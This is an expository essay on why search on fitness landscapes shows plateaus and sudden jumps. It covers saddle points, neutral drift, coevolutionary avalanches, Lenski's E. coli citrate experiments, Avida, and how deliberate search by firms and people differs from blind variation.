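They estimate that the plateaus are pronounced only if harmful mutations outnumber beneficial ones by a factor of at least *N*. An animal population of 100,000 with ten million protein-coding sites has about 190 million possible single changes. If half are harmful, pronounced plateaus require that fewer than about 1,000 be beneficial, which they consider realistic for a well-adapted species. Early forms of life probably had many more improvements available and so may have evolved without stasis. By analogy, a young technology with many obvious improvements should show shorter plateaus than a mature one.

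The waits also lengthen as a population approaches a peak. If ten beneficial mutations remain and can occur in any order, the first appears after about 10,000 generations in the example above, and the last takes another 100,000 after the ninth. The ten waits add up to about 293,000 generations, even if every mutant succeeds. No further improvement follows the last and longest wait. Bakhtin and colleagues calculate that the time a large population needs to leave a true peak grows exponentially with the population's size.

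They believe such peaks are uncommon compared with saddle points. A genome can vary in millions of directions and is unlikely to be at its best in all of them, so there should usually be a way up. Mathematical results for certain random landscapes support the claim that saddle points greatly outnumber peaks. These counts can mislead, however, because climbing leads away from typical designs and towards those with few remaining improvements. On a large, fully random NK landscape, for example, very few designs are peaks, yet a typical walk reaches one within a few steps. So whether a stalled search is at a saddle point or a peak depends on how far it has already climbed.

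Once the new type has taken over, the population's average fitness has risen by that type's advantage, which is 5% in the example. The model doesn't predict the size of jumps in general. Bakhtin and colleagues add that one beneficial mutation may make others beneficial, so several could follow in quick succession, but they don't calculate how often this happens. A plateau can end this way without an unusual environmental event.

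### Drift that the score does not reveal

Bakhtin and colleagues ignore movement among the genotypes within a type, but in other models this movement eventually ends a plateau. Many genetic changes have no effect on fitness, and a chain of them can alter a genotype greatly. Biologists call a connected set of equally fit genotypes a neutral network. A population drifting through one may reach a genotype that a single further change would improve.

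*Neutrality in Technological Landscapes* (Lobo, Miller and Fontana, 2004) applies the idea to firms. Earlier landscape models predicted that firms searching close to their current practice would get stuck, but firms in market economies routinely improve their products. Lobo and colleagues suggest that tinkering with no measurable effect helps firms get unstuck. They model this tinkering by rounding the scores of an NK landscape into *M* equal bins. A search accepts any change that keeps it in the same bin or moves it to a higher one.

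In the three-part landscape with *K* = 2 from the previous section, for example, an adaptive walk got stuck at 010, which scored 0.60, although 101 scored 0.80. Suppose an evaluator can distinguish only three grades, with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3. The designs 010, 000 and 001 score 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, so all receive the middle grade. The search can then drift from 010 to 000 and on to 001, which is one change away from 101.

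| Current design | Exact score | Grade | Chance that the next trial reaches 101 | Average number of trials still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | 0.60 | Middle | 0 | 18 |
| 000 | 0.50 | Middle | 0 | 15 |
| 001 | 0.40 | Middle | 1/3 | 9 |

The recorded grade stays flat while the search gets closer to a jump. In this example the exact score falls during that time, and the search crosses the valley only because the grading is too coarse to register the drop. Coarse grading also makes the later rise look more abrupt, because any change in the record is at least one whole grade.

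Lobo and colleagues simulated technologies with 100 processes, each of which could take three forms. They chose values of *K* (about 29, 49, 69 and 79) to give correlations of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 between the scores of neighbouring designs. They then compared ordinary adaptive walks with searches that used between 10 and 25 bins, running a thousand searches for each setting.

On the smoother landscapes, rounding made the searches slower and tended to leave them with worse designs. Drifting wasted time there because ordinary climbing already worked well. On the most rugged landscape, where the correlation was 0.2, rounding led to better designs, and an intermediate number of bins gave the best balance between speed and final fitness. Very wide bins give a search too little guidance. With 10 bins, a search in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 gets none until it finds a design above 0.6 by chance, and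 fewer than one random design in 3,000 scores that high.

The simulations therefore support the claim that neutral change can promote innovation, but not that it does so in general. Lobo and colleagues also point out that rounding does not guarantee long paths of designs with the same grade, and that high ruggedness may break such paths up. They expect neutrality to matter more in models explicitly designed to contain these paths.

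Drift makes the timing of a jump hard to predict. Lobo and colleagues note that for a random walk along a single path of length *l*, the chance of not having reached the better region after *t* steps falls in proportion to *l*/√*t*. Cutting that chance to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many steps. A path twice as long takes about four times as long to cross. The size of the jump depends on which region borders the network at the point of exit, which can't be inferred from the length of the wait.

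Lobo and colleagues' clearest example from technology is refactoring, in which programmers rewrite software without changing what it does. Users notice nothing, but the new code may be much easier to extend. The researchers concede that such work stops being neutral once programmers make ease of modification a goal, because they can then judge it directly. A history of visible features would still show no progress, though the programmers would know they had made some. The paper includes no measurements showing that refactoring leads to sudden improvements.

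### Changes that spread to neighbours

The landscape has stayed fixed so far, but Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, studied species whose landscapes depend on one another. In their example, a frog evolves a sticky tongue, which makes slippery feet an advantage for the fly. In the model, each part of a species depends on *K* other parts of the same species and on *C* parts of every species with which it interacts. When one species changes, the scores of its neighbours' designs change too, so a species that was on a peak may suddenly be able to improve.

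In one simulation, eight species with 24 parts each took turns trying single changes. Their average fitness rose quickly at first, then more slowly, with longer and longer intervals without change. Now and then a change in one species set off a burst of changes in many others. After about 1,600 generations, every species was on a local peak given the state of the others, and all change stopped.

Whether such a system stops changing depends on the balance between *K* and *C*. When *K* is larger than *C*, peaks are so common that all the species are soon on peaks at the same time. When *C* is larger, each move disturbs the neighbours so much that they may keep changing for a very long time. Near the boundary, Kauffman and Johnsen found chain reactions of all sizes, which they called avalanches. Their sizes followed a power law, so each doubling in size reduced their frequency by the same factor.

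The physicists Per Bak and Kim Sneppen reduced the idea to a simple model in 1993. Species sit in a ring, each with a random fitness between 0 and 1. At every step, the species with the lowest fitness and its two neighbours receive new random values. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* explains that after a long time nearly all values lie above a threshold of about 0.667. An avalanche begins when the lowest fitness is at the threshold and ends when all values are above it again. Its size is the number of steps in between.

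Here is an invented avalanche of two steps on a ring of six species.

| Stage | Fitness of the six species | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70, 0.90, 0.68, 0.80, 0.95, 0.75 | 0.80 |
| After step 1 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.10, 0.85, 0.95, 0.75 | 0.63 |
| After step 2 | 0.70, 0.72, 0.88, 0.69, 0.95, 0.75 | 0.78 |

The third species started with the lowest value, 0.68. Replacing it also changed the value of the second species, which had been high at 0.90. The average ended slightly lower than it started, and the highest value never changed.

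*Self-Organization of Complex Systems* notes that, for any one species, the model produces long stasis interrupted by bursts of activity. A species stays the same as long as neither it nor a neighbour is the lowest on the ring. How long this lasts depends on events elsewhere, so the species' own history is a poor guide to when it will next change.

The size of an avalanche is also very hard to predict while it is happening. *Self-Organization and Complex Networks* (2008) gives 1.073 as the exponent of the power law. With that exponent, on a very large ring, an avalanche that has lasted 100 steps would have about an 85% chance of lasting 1,000. Avalanches of all sizes begin the same way, with the replacement of one weak species and its neighbours.

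A large avalanche does not bring a large improvement, however. Once the ring has settled, the values are spread between 0.667 and 1, and their average stays near 0.83 however many avalanches pass. The first step of an avalanche usually lowers the average, because it replaces one value near 0.667 and two that average 0.83 with three that average only 0.5. The remaining steps repair the loss, so the size of an avalanche measures how long the repair took. To study average fitness, *Different hierarchy of avalanches observed in Bak-Sneppen evolution model* has to introduce it as a separate quantity. Kauffman and Johnsen likewise report that the avalanches in their model typically include falls in fitness, which is why they connect large avalanches with extinctions.

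The ring does improve while it is settling, but a larger avalanche then mainly means a longer wait for the next small gain. The lowest fitness on the ring rises towards the threshold of 0.667 in tiny steps, and an avalanche precedes each step. With 500 species and the lowest value at 0.5, the next rise is only about 0.001. The average avalanche becomes about 6.5 times as long whenever the remaining distance to the threshold halves.

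The same confusion can arise with technology. When a new component forces many other products to change, a count of redesigns or releases will show a burst, but some of those changes may only restore compatibility. Such a burst is evidence of greater capability only if performance on a fixed task also rises.

A power law is not good evidence of avalanches either. Newman's *A model of mass extinction* presents a model in which species never affect one another and die out only from environmental stress. The model reproduced all the fossil evidence that others had attributed to chain reactions, including the power law in the sizes of extinctions. The fossil record is also too sparse to establish the power law firmly, and an exponential distribution fits the data acceptably too. If a power law is fitted, its estimated exponent is near 2, well above the value in Bak and Sneppen's model.

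### Telling the mechanisms apart

The four mechanisms differ most in what happens during a plateau.

| Mechanism | What changes during the plateau | What ends it | What the jump is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversions | Nothing | A structural change that happens to help | Anything from one further step to a climb larger than the first |
| Saddle points | Nothing lasting until a successful mutant appears | The spread of that mutant | The advantage of the new type, plus any improvements it makes possible |
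| Neutral networks | The design, though not its recorded score | A small change made from the right place | The difference between neighbouring networks |
| Coupled landscapes | Possibly other species, which may alter the landscape | A change in a neighbour | Possibly a loss |

A forecaster who looks only at the best score cannot tell whether a flat stretch conceals progress. Years of apparently fruitless work may have brought a jump closer on a neutral network, but they bring it no closer in the model with inversions. On coupled landscapes, the forecaster would need to watch a different species or industry. The mechanisms can also operate together. For example, a population may drift through a neutral network while it waits at a saddle point.

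The lengths of many plateaus could provide some evidence of whether the chance of success was constant or the wait came from drift along a long path. Very long waits are rare when the chance is constant, while drift produces many more of them. But a single history contains few plateaus, and a mixture of easy and hard problems, each with its own constant chance of success, can also produce an excess of long waits.

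A more direct test is to restart the search many times from a design saved early in the plateau and from one saved late, then compare the average waits. The two averages should be equal in the model with inversions. In the three-part example of drift, restarts from 010 take 18 trials on average and restarts from 001 take 9. Individual waits vary so much that detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 20 restarts from each saved design.

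## Experiments with evolving bacteria and digital organisms

Bacteria offer a fair test of these models because their mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that mutations protecting the gut bacterium *E. coli* against a virus arise before the bacteria are exposed to the virus, so they can't be a response to it. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations from a descendant of the strain Luria and Delbrück had used, and they have evolved separately since.

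Lenski describes the routine in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. Every day someone moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold over 6.6 generations, running out of food at about 500 million cells. They don't swap genes, so every improvement must come from new mutations. The laboratory freezes samples at regular intervals. To measure fitness, researchers thaw a sample and let it compete with the original strain. A fitness of 1.3 means the sample grows 30% faster than the original.

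Lenski and Travisano (1995) estimate in *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification* that each population had produced about two billion mutations by generation 10,000. That is enough for every possible change of a single DNA letter to have occurred more than a hundred times, although chance soon eliminates most new mutants.

### Steps and smooth curves from the same flasks

In 1996 Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported that cell size had grown in steps. They had measured it about every 100 generations (15 days) for 3,000 generations. According to Scientific American's *Score One for Punk Eek*, size hardly changed for the first few hundred generations, then rose by almost 30%, and after another pause rose again. Critics replied that the steps appeared only because the team had sampled so often. Eldredge warned that his theory concerned multicellular animals that reproduce sexually.

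Cell size is only a stand-in for fitness. Lenski and Travisano found that the two rose together within each population, but at any given time the populations with the largest cells were not reliably the fittest. Fitness also rose in steps, though. When they measured one population every 100 generations for its first 2,000 generations, a curve with three steps fitted the results very well. Its fitness seemed to rise smoothly, at a slowing rate, when they measured it every 500 generations up to generation 10,000.

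Ordinary mutations can produce such steps because a successful mutation barely affects the population's average until it is common, and then takes over quickly. The steps were therefore real, although the critics were right that coarser sampling would have hidden them.

Averaging across populations also hides sudden jumps in fitness. Lenski's group estimated from the fitness data that about 3.7 mutations or groups of mutations swept through each population in the first 2,000 generations. The twelve populations together would then have had about 44 sweeps, or about 11 between two measurements 500 generations apart. Each sweep would have raised the overall average by only a twelfth as much as it raised fitness in its own population. A neural network's smooth error curve may likewise average over many abilities that the network acquires suddenly.

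In *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009) traced one early sweep to a single inserted DNA letter. The mutation raised fitness by about 5%, a modest step, and spread between generations 500 and 1,500. None of the other eleven populations had a mutation in that region even after 20,000 generations.

Sweeps also overlapped more than Lenski had expected. Genome sequencing later found about 7.5 mutations per population by generation 2,000, many of them beneficial. Bakhtin and colleagues' saddle-point model assumes improvements are rare enough to spread one at a time, so it fits this early period only roughly.

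Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski (2013) fitted two curves to the average fitness over 50,000 generations. The hyperbola 1 + *at*/(*t* + *b*), where *t* is the number of generations, approaches a ceiling of 1 + *a*, while the power law (1 + *bt*)ᵃ slows down but has no ceiling. The table gives an invented pair of curves that agree at generations 2,000 and 10,000.

| Generation | Power law (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.005) | Hyperbola (*a* = 0.598, *b* = 2,413) |
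|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 10,000 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 50,000 | 1.74 | 1.57 |
| 500,000 | 2.19 | 1.60 |

The hyperbola and the power law both fitted the real data closely, with correlations of 0.969 and 0.981 respectively, according to Lenski's slides for a 2017 talk at KITP, a physics institute in California. But when the team used only the early data, the hyperbola consistently underestimated later fitness. The LTEE's *Endless Adaptations*, a page on the experiment's website, reports that a power law fitted to the first 20,000 generations predicted the rest much more accurately.

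Every population of the bacteria was still adapting after 61,500 generations, according to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*. Lenski and Travisano had earlier concluded from the first 10,000 generations that the bacteria had "run out of ways" to become much better adapted, as the average fitness gain had fallen from 0.108 per thousand generations early on to 0.008. Progress had slowed but not stopped, so a forecast that assumed a ceiling would have been wrong.

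The slowdown is also weak evidence that the landscape is rugged. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) shows that very different models can reproduce it, including some in which mutations don't directly affect one another's value. The differences between the populations are not clear evidence of ruggedness either. At generation 10,000 their fitness had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with an average gain of 0.48. Lenski and Travisano concluded that the populations were approaching peaks of different heights, but acknowledged that they might instead be climbing slowly along different ridges, which fits the later gains better.

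Lenski and Travisano never saw one change set off a cascade of others after a period of near-stasis. They suggested that twelve populations and 10,000 generations might be too few to observe such an event.

### Citrate after 31,000 generations

The liquid in the flasks has always contained citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't feed on it when oxygen is present, because the gene for the necessary transporter stays switched off. Around generation 31,000, one population acquired a weak ability to use it. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) traces this ability to a duplication of a stretch of DNA, which placed the transporter gene under the control of a switch that works in oxygen. By generation 33,000, better citrate users had taken over and the population had grown several-fold. According to Lenski,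 none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability by generation 75,000.

Citrate use had plateaued while general fitness kept improving. The jump came from a DNA rearrangement, like the late jumps in Trujillo and colleagues' simulations. But those simulations imply that bacteria from early and late in the plateau should have had the same chance of jumping.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this in 2008 by thawing bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. According to their summary, reproduced in Khan (2008), *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*, they found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among 9 trillion cells from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. By about generation 20,000, something had made the jump more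 likely, although no cell could yet feed on citrate.

Competition between mutants is part of the explanation. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, researchers put the first citrate mutation into bacteria from different periods. The mutation was slightly beneficial in the ancestor, but its carriers would have lost out to rivals with larger improvements on glucose. Other mutations then made it harmful, and still later ones made it beneficial again. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* links the restored benefit to the population's adaptation to feeding on acetate, a waste product.

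By then, large improvements on glucose had become rare. This slowdown helped make the jump possible because it let weak citrate users survive long enough to acquire a second mutation. That mutation let them recapture a nutrient that cells lose when they take in citrate.

*Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that after the jump, citrate users adapted quickly during 2,500 generations with citrate as their only food, though many cells died and some populations appeared to lose fitness. In the original flask, a minority that couldn't use citrate survived beside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. Lenski's group restarted 20 populations from each of two earlier points to find out why, but the extinction never happened again. He suspects that a change in water quality or a laboratory mistake may have caused it, which would mean that a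 sudden change can come from outside the evolutionary search even in a very controlled experiment.

### Selecting for citrate use directly

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained citrate users far sooner by changing the feeding schedule. They gave some cultures citrate as their only food. Others also received enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, then had only citrate for the rest of the week. The team isolated 46 independent mutants, some after as few as 12 generations, but bacteria without the transporter gene never produced citrate users. When the team used the ancestor of Lenski's populations and his concentration of citrate, 6 of 12 cultures produced citrate users within nine weeks, or about 60 generations.

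Van Hofwegen and colleagues blame the long delay on Lenski's daily transfers. A weak citrate user has an advantage only in the hours after the glucose runs out. The next transfer discards 99% of the cells and supplies fresh glucose, which favours fast growers. The ancestral strain also has a genetic defect that makes the second mutation harder to obtain. The comparison isn't exact, because the mutants from this strain had reached only weak citrate use when the team stopped growing them.

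They also estimate that the two necessary mutations should occur together in about one in 10¹⁴ cells. Lenski's populations had produced roughly 3 × 10¹³ cells in total by generation 33,000, so one success by then would not be very surprising. But a fixed chance per cell doesn't explain why later samples succeeded more often than earlier ones.

Researchers still disagree about what these results show. Lenski called the 2008 result "perhaps the most rigorous, clear-cut demonstration" of the role of history in evolution, as Grant reported in *Evolution loves history*. Van Hofwegen and colleagues call the rarity of the trait an artefact of the experimental conditions, and deny that the trait marks the origin of a new species or a gene with a new function. Minnich and Hovde (2025) still argue in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that the trait's failure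 to appear in the other flasks is misleading.

In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor calls the debate "more about semantics than science". Some of the confusion does come from the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that the word can mean either that an event is unlikely and unpredictable, or that it depends on an earlier event and is quite likely once that earlier event has happened.

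The two sets of results on the length of the plateau are compatible. Blount, Borland and Lenski compared bacteria with different histories under the same conditions and found that history mattered. Van Hofwegen and colleagues took bacteria without that history, changed the conditions and greatly shortened the wait for citrate use. They propose thawing samples from all twelve populations and testing them under their own schedule, which would show whether the other eleven have kept or lost the potential to use citrate.

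### Rewarding intermediate steps

Computer programs allow a cleaner test because the experimenter sets the rewards. The organisms in Avida, a software platform created in 1993, are programs that copy themselves one instruction at a time. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains that a copying error replaces an instruction with one chosen at random, so variation is blind here too. Most errors are harmful or have no effect. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes how an organism that performs certain calculations receives extra processor time and so reproduces faster.

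In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida to study how a complex function evolves. The hardest function, EQU, compares two binary numbers digit by digit and marks where they match. The organisms have only one built-in logical operation, NAND, and must build the other functions from it. NOT takes one NAND, AND takes two and EQU takes at least five. EQU evolved in some populations when simpler functions also earned processor time, but in none when only EQU earned it.

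Intermediate rewards can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a function needs five particular changes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring per trial. If every change is rewarded, an adaptive walk can keep them one by one and needs about 5,000 trials. If only the complete set is rewarded and the search discards partial sets, all five must occur in the same trial, which takes 10¹⁵ trials on average. Real populations fall between these extremes because unrewarded changes can survive for a while, as the first citrate mutation did.

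The length of a plateau therefore depends on both what the environment rewards and which changes are possible. Changing the rewards in Avida leaves each program's neighbours the same but changes their scores, so a plateau can become a series of improvements. Similarly, *E. coli* took 31,000 generations to begin using citrate under one feeding schedule and about 60 or fewer under another. A forecaster who expects the next plateau to last as long as earlier ones must assume the rewards will stay the same.

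Rewards can also change without an experimenter intervening. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes an Avida experiment with parasites, which infect a host by performing one of the functions the host uses to gather resources. A host can escape by switching to functions that the parasites lack. Hosts that evolved with parasites developed more complex functions than hosts that evolved without them.

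## How deliberate search differs from blind variation

Unlike mutations, researchers' proposals draw on theory and on what has already failed. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell nevertheless argued that creative thinking works by blind variation and selective retention, meaning that people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, test them, and keep those that do. Evolutionary models may describe research quite well if he was right, but otherwise the length of plateaus and the size of jumps will also depend on what researchers know.

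### The case that discovery is blind

Someone who already knows that an idea will work discovers nothing by trying it, so even a clever person who goes beyond existing knowledge can't be sure of success. A search can be blind in this sense without being random. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) counts a systematic sweep through a grid of possibilities as blind, because the searcher has no reason to expect success at one point rather than another. His example is James Watson fitting together models of the four DNA bases. Watson knew that one of four arrangements had to be right but not which one, so he tried them.

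The usual objection is that researchers rule out most bad ideas before testing anything. No chemist today would explain a reaction by phlogiston, the substance that burning was once supposed to release. Campbell's followers reply that the knowledge behind such judgments came from earlier trial and error. *The Principle of Blind Variation* traces all knowledge back to blind attempts whose results somebody remembered. That may be a good account of where knowledge comes from, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because the wait for the next improvement depends on how good today's proposals are, not on where the knowledge behind them came from.

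Gabora (2013) objects to the selection half of the theory. Picasso made a series of sketches for *Guernica*, and each sketch changed the standard by which he judged the next, so the sketches never competed under one criterion the way members of a generation do. This is a serious problem for a theory of painting, but it matters less for engineers working towards a fixed numerical target, although they too sometimes change the target.

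Simonton, the main defender of Campbell's theory since the 1980s, now concedes several errors. He equated "blind" with "random," called the theory Darwinian though Campbell didn't cite Darwin, and applied it to finished works instead of the trial ideas behind them.

### Degrees of blindness

Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the dispute lasted half a century because neither side defined its terms. He gives each idea three values between 0 and 1: the initial probability that the person comes up with it (*p*), how useful it is (*u*), and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand (*v*). The closer *v* is to 0, the blinder the idea. Its "sightedness" is *puv* and its creativity is (1 − *p*)*u*(1 − *v*). An idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both, so the same idea can be partly guided and partly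 blind.

These formulas imply that highly creative ideas must be largely blind, but only because the definition of creativity includes surprise. Simonton acknowledges that the result can look like a tautology. Applying the formulas also requires numbers for what goes on inside someone's head.

A search on a landscape allows a more direct test. Let *q* be the share of all allowed changes that would improve the current design, and *r* the share of the changes people propose that would. If *r*/*q* is 1, the proposals are no better than blind ones. If it is 100, the expected wait for an improvement is a hundred times shorter, at 1/*r* trials instead of 1/*q*. A ratio below 1 means that people's theory makes their proposals worse than blind ones. One could use the same ratio to rate a language model that proposes changes to programs. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks,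 would have a very high ratio for small steps because it calculates the direction in which the error falls.

If deliberate search is faster than blind search by a constant factor, every plateau is shorter but the pattern stays the same. On a fully random landscape, the expected wait roughly doubles after each improvement. A search with a hundredfold advantage therefore gets between six and seven improvements further than a blind search before its waits become as long, and they keep doubling after that. For progress to be steady, the advantage would also have to double with each improvement, so knowledge would have to grow as fast as the problem gets harder.

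### Changing two linked parts together

In *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation*, Frenken, Marengo and Valente give a small landscape, with three parts and *K* = 2, on which this kind of knowledge makes a difference.

| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.70 (peak) |
| 011 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.83 (peak) |
| 101 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.43 |

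An adaptive walk that reaches 010 stops there, because every single change (to 110, 000 or 011) lowers the score. Switching part 1 on and part 2 off in the same trial leads to 100, the best design. The other two pairs of changes fail, with scores of 0.43 and 0.50. If a search can change two parts at once, this landscape has only one peak. Frenken and colleagues conclude that the number of peaks depends on the search method as well as the landscape.

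Trying every pair is easy with three parts, but 100 parts make 4,950 pairs, so it helps to know which parts are linked. Two parts are linked if some contribution to the score depends on both. At a local peak, changing two unlinked parts together never helps, because the effect is the sum of two changes that each fail to improve the score. Suppose the 100 parts form 50 linked pairs, and changing only one of those pairs would improve the score. Someone who tries pairs in random order without repeating any needs about 2,500 trials on average, while someone who knows the links needs about 25. Knowing the links shortens the plateau, but the jump is the same size either way.

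### Choosing how far to search

A firm can choose between adjusting its product and starting over, whereas mutation involves no such choice. Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (1998), in *Optimal Search on a Technology Landscape*, worked out the best choice when innovation has a cost. A firm with a poor or average technology should search far from what it has, then search closer and closer as its technology improves.

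A calculation on an NK landscape with *N* = 100 and *K* = 9 shows why. The correlation between the old and new scores is 0.90 after one change, 0.52 after six, and practically zero after a long jump. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average gain per trial, counting failures as zero, is as follows:

| Current score | One change | Six changes | Long jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
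| One standard deviation above average | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The widest search is best for an average design, but a long jump loses what is good about a better one, as Kauffman and Levin also argued. From a design two standard deviations above the average, only about 2% of long jumps succeed, compared with 32% of single changes. The successful long jumps gain more, however: 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for successful single changes.

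These figures describe a typical design with a given score. At a local peak, no single change improves the design, and the best search distance is greater. A searcher who notices this and searches further away will leave the peak sooner than one who keeps testing small changes. Lobo and Macready (1999), in *Landscapes*, use distance to distinguish dramatic innovations from minor improvements.

Choosing the search distance well can therefore shorten a plateau and occasionally produce a larger jump, but it doesn't make large late jumps typical. Kauffman and colleagues still find diminishing returns to search, and in their model distant search works best at the beginning.

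### Rough maps and looking ahead

In 2000 Giovanni Gavetti and Daniel Levinthal gave their simulated firms a simplified picture of the landscape. *Modeling Directed Local Search Strategies on Technology Landscapes* (Hovhannisian, 2004) describes the model as one in which a firm builds a partial representation, finds the best position on it, and moves there directly. The firm then searches locally by trial and error.

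Suppose a firm on the three-part landscape has a map that shows only part 3, giving the average score of all designs with each setting. The average is 0.66 with part 3 off and 0.47 with it on. The firm switches part 3 off, which rules out half the designs and leaves both peaks. A map that shows parts 1 and 2 would give a firm stuck at 010, the lower peak, no reason to move, because the average is 0.62 for the settings of both peaks. A rough map can therefore help a firm find good designs quickly but fail to show how to get from a good design to a better one.

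The map's usefulness also depends on how rugged the landscape is. On a fully random landscape with many parts, all the averages would be nearly equal, so the map would be almost useless.

If the landscape has enough structure, a new map can let a stalled search change many parts at once with a better chance of success than a blind long jump. This could end a plateau and produce a large jump. Local search would then bring further gains for a while, much as single-part changes followed a lucky inversion in the simulations of Trujillo and colleagues. The timing would depend on when someone draws a better map, which Gavetti and Levinthal's model of search doesn't predict.

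Hovhannisian's own model has no long jumps. Its firms move one part at a time, but they differ in breadth, the number of options they compare before each move, and in depth, the number of moves they look ahead. He compares them to chess players. A player who compares many moves but looks only one move ahead is still stuck at 010, because all three possible moves lower the score. Breadth alone therefore doesn't end a plateau at a local peak or make the next jump larger. A player who looks two moves ahead sees the 0.83 at 100 and accepts a temporary fall to 0.63 on the way. A chart of the best score so far would stay flat during that detour and then rise by 0.13.

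The number of possible designs grows rapidly with the number of changes a firm considers at once. With 100 parts, 4,950 designs are exactly two changes away, 161,700 are three changes away and about 3.9 million are four changes away. Unless theory rules out nearly all of them, a firm can look only a few changes ahead.

### Splitting the problem

A design with 12 parts, each with two options, has 4,096 versions. If the parts fall into three independent blocks of four, each block has 16 versions, and a designer can find the best design by testing 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 block versions. Frenken and colleagues compared this way of searching with others by simulating 180 searchers who tried changing one block at a time. The searchers used blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 parts, with 30 searchers for each size.

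On a landscape made of blocks of four, searchers who used smaller blocks soon got stuck on local peaks. Those who used blocks of four all found the best design quickly. Those who used blocks of 12 could make any change, so they also found the best design, but far more slowly.

The best method didn't always win when searchers competed. In another simulation, copies of more successful searchers replaced the 30 worst after every 10 trials. Searchers who divided the design correctly usually took over when the landscape consisted of separate blocks. But when all 12 parts formed a single block, only searchers who treated the design as a whole were certain to find the best one eventually. Searchers who used smaller blocks displaced them by reaching a fairly good design sooner. A competitive industry may likewise settle on methods that bring quick gains and then a plateau.

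Few real problems divide into fully independent parts. Frenken and colleagues found that even a few randomly placed links make an exact division nearly impossible, although a designer who accepts a solution slightly below the best can work with much smaller blocks. The three-part landscape shows the danger of ignoring links. From 000, switching on part 1 raises the score from 0.47 to 0.83, and switching on part 2 instead raises it to 0.70. If two departments made these changes at the same time, they would end up at 110, which scores 0.63, lower than either change alone.

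Baumann and Siggelkow's *Dealing with Complexity* studies a compromise in which designers start with a few parts and add the rest later. Team New Zealand designed an America's Cup yacht this way, working first on the hull with only very simple keels and leaving the mast and sails until later. In the paper's simulations of highly interdependent designs, adding parts in steps led to better final designs than searching over all the parts from the start. It worked best when the parts that influence many others came first. It also took longer and could lose its advantage under time pressure.

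Splitting a problem into blocks shortens plateaus when the blocks are roughly right, but it tends to make each step smaller. If three blocks count equally, a gain in one raises the total by only a third as much. Hovhannisian adds that highly interdependent designs score worse on average but have a higher best possible score. He quotes a warning from Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson that companies that make their technology predictable create a landscape "that's easier to navigate – but one that may produce fewer breakthroughs".

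### Borrowing from other designs

Researchers can also combine parts of designs that different teams have already improved. Suppose a product's score is the average of the scores of its two independent halves. One team has brought the first half to 0.8 and left the second at 0.5, and a rival has done the opposite, so both products score 0.65. Combining the better halves gives 0.80 in a single trial, even if each team needed hundreds of trials to improve its own half. Recombination can therefore shorten a plateau and enlarge the jump that ends it, because it adds several teams' accumulated gains in one step. It requires access to the other team's design, which some research contests provide by publishing the leading entry.

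The benefit of combining two designs disappears when the halves of a design are strongly linked. On the three-part landscape, the only new combinations of the peaks 010 and 100 are 000 and 110, which score 0.47 and 0.63, less than either parent. On a fully random landscape, a new mixture of two excellent designs is no better on average than a randomly chosen design.

Copying a whole solution avoids this problem because its parts already fit together. *Rugged landscapes* simulates organisations, such as hospitals, that try to improve their practice through local trial and error, solutions proven elsewhere, or a mixture of the two. With 10 parts and a low *K*, local trial and error did well on its own. As *K* increased, the mixture did best. Copying a solution can suddenly improve an organisation's performance, but it doesn't move the frontier, because someone else had already reached that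 level.

### People searching NK landscapes

Laboratory experiments can show how far people depart from an adaptive walk. Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, asked participants to solve problems generated by the NK model. People searched close to their current design after a success and gradually searched further away after failures. Task complexity affected this behaviour only indirectly, by changing how often people succeeded. They also tended to give up on local improvements too early.

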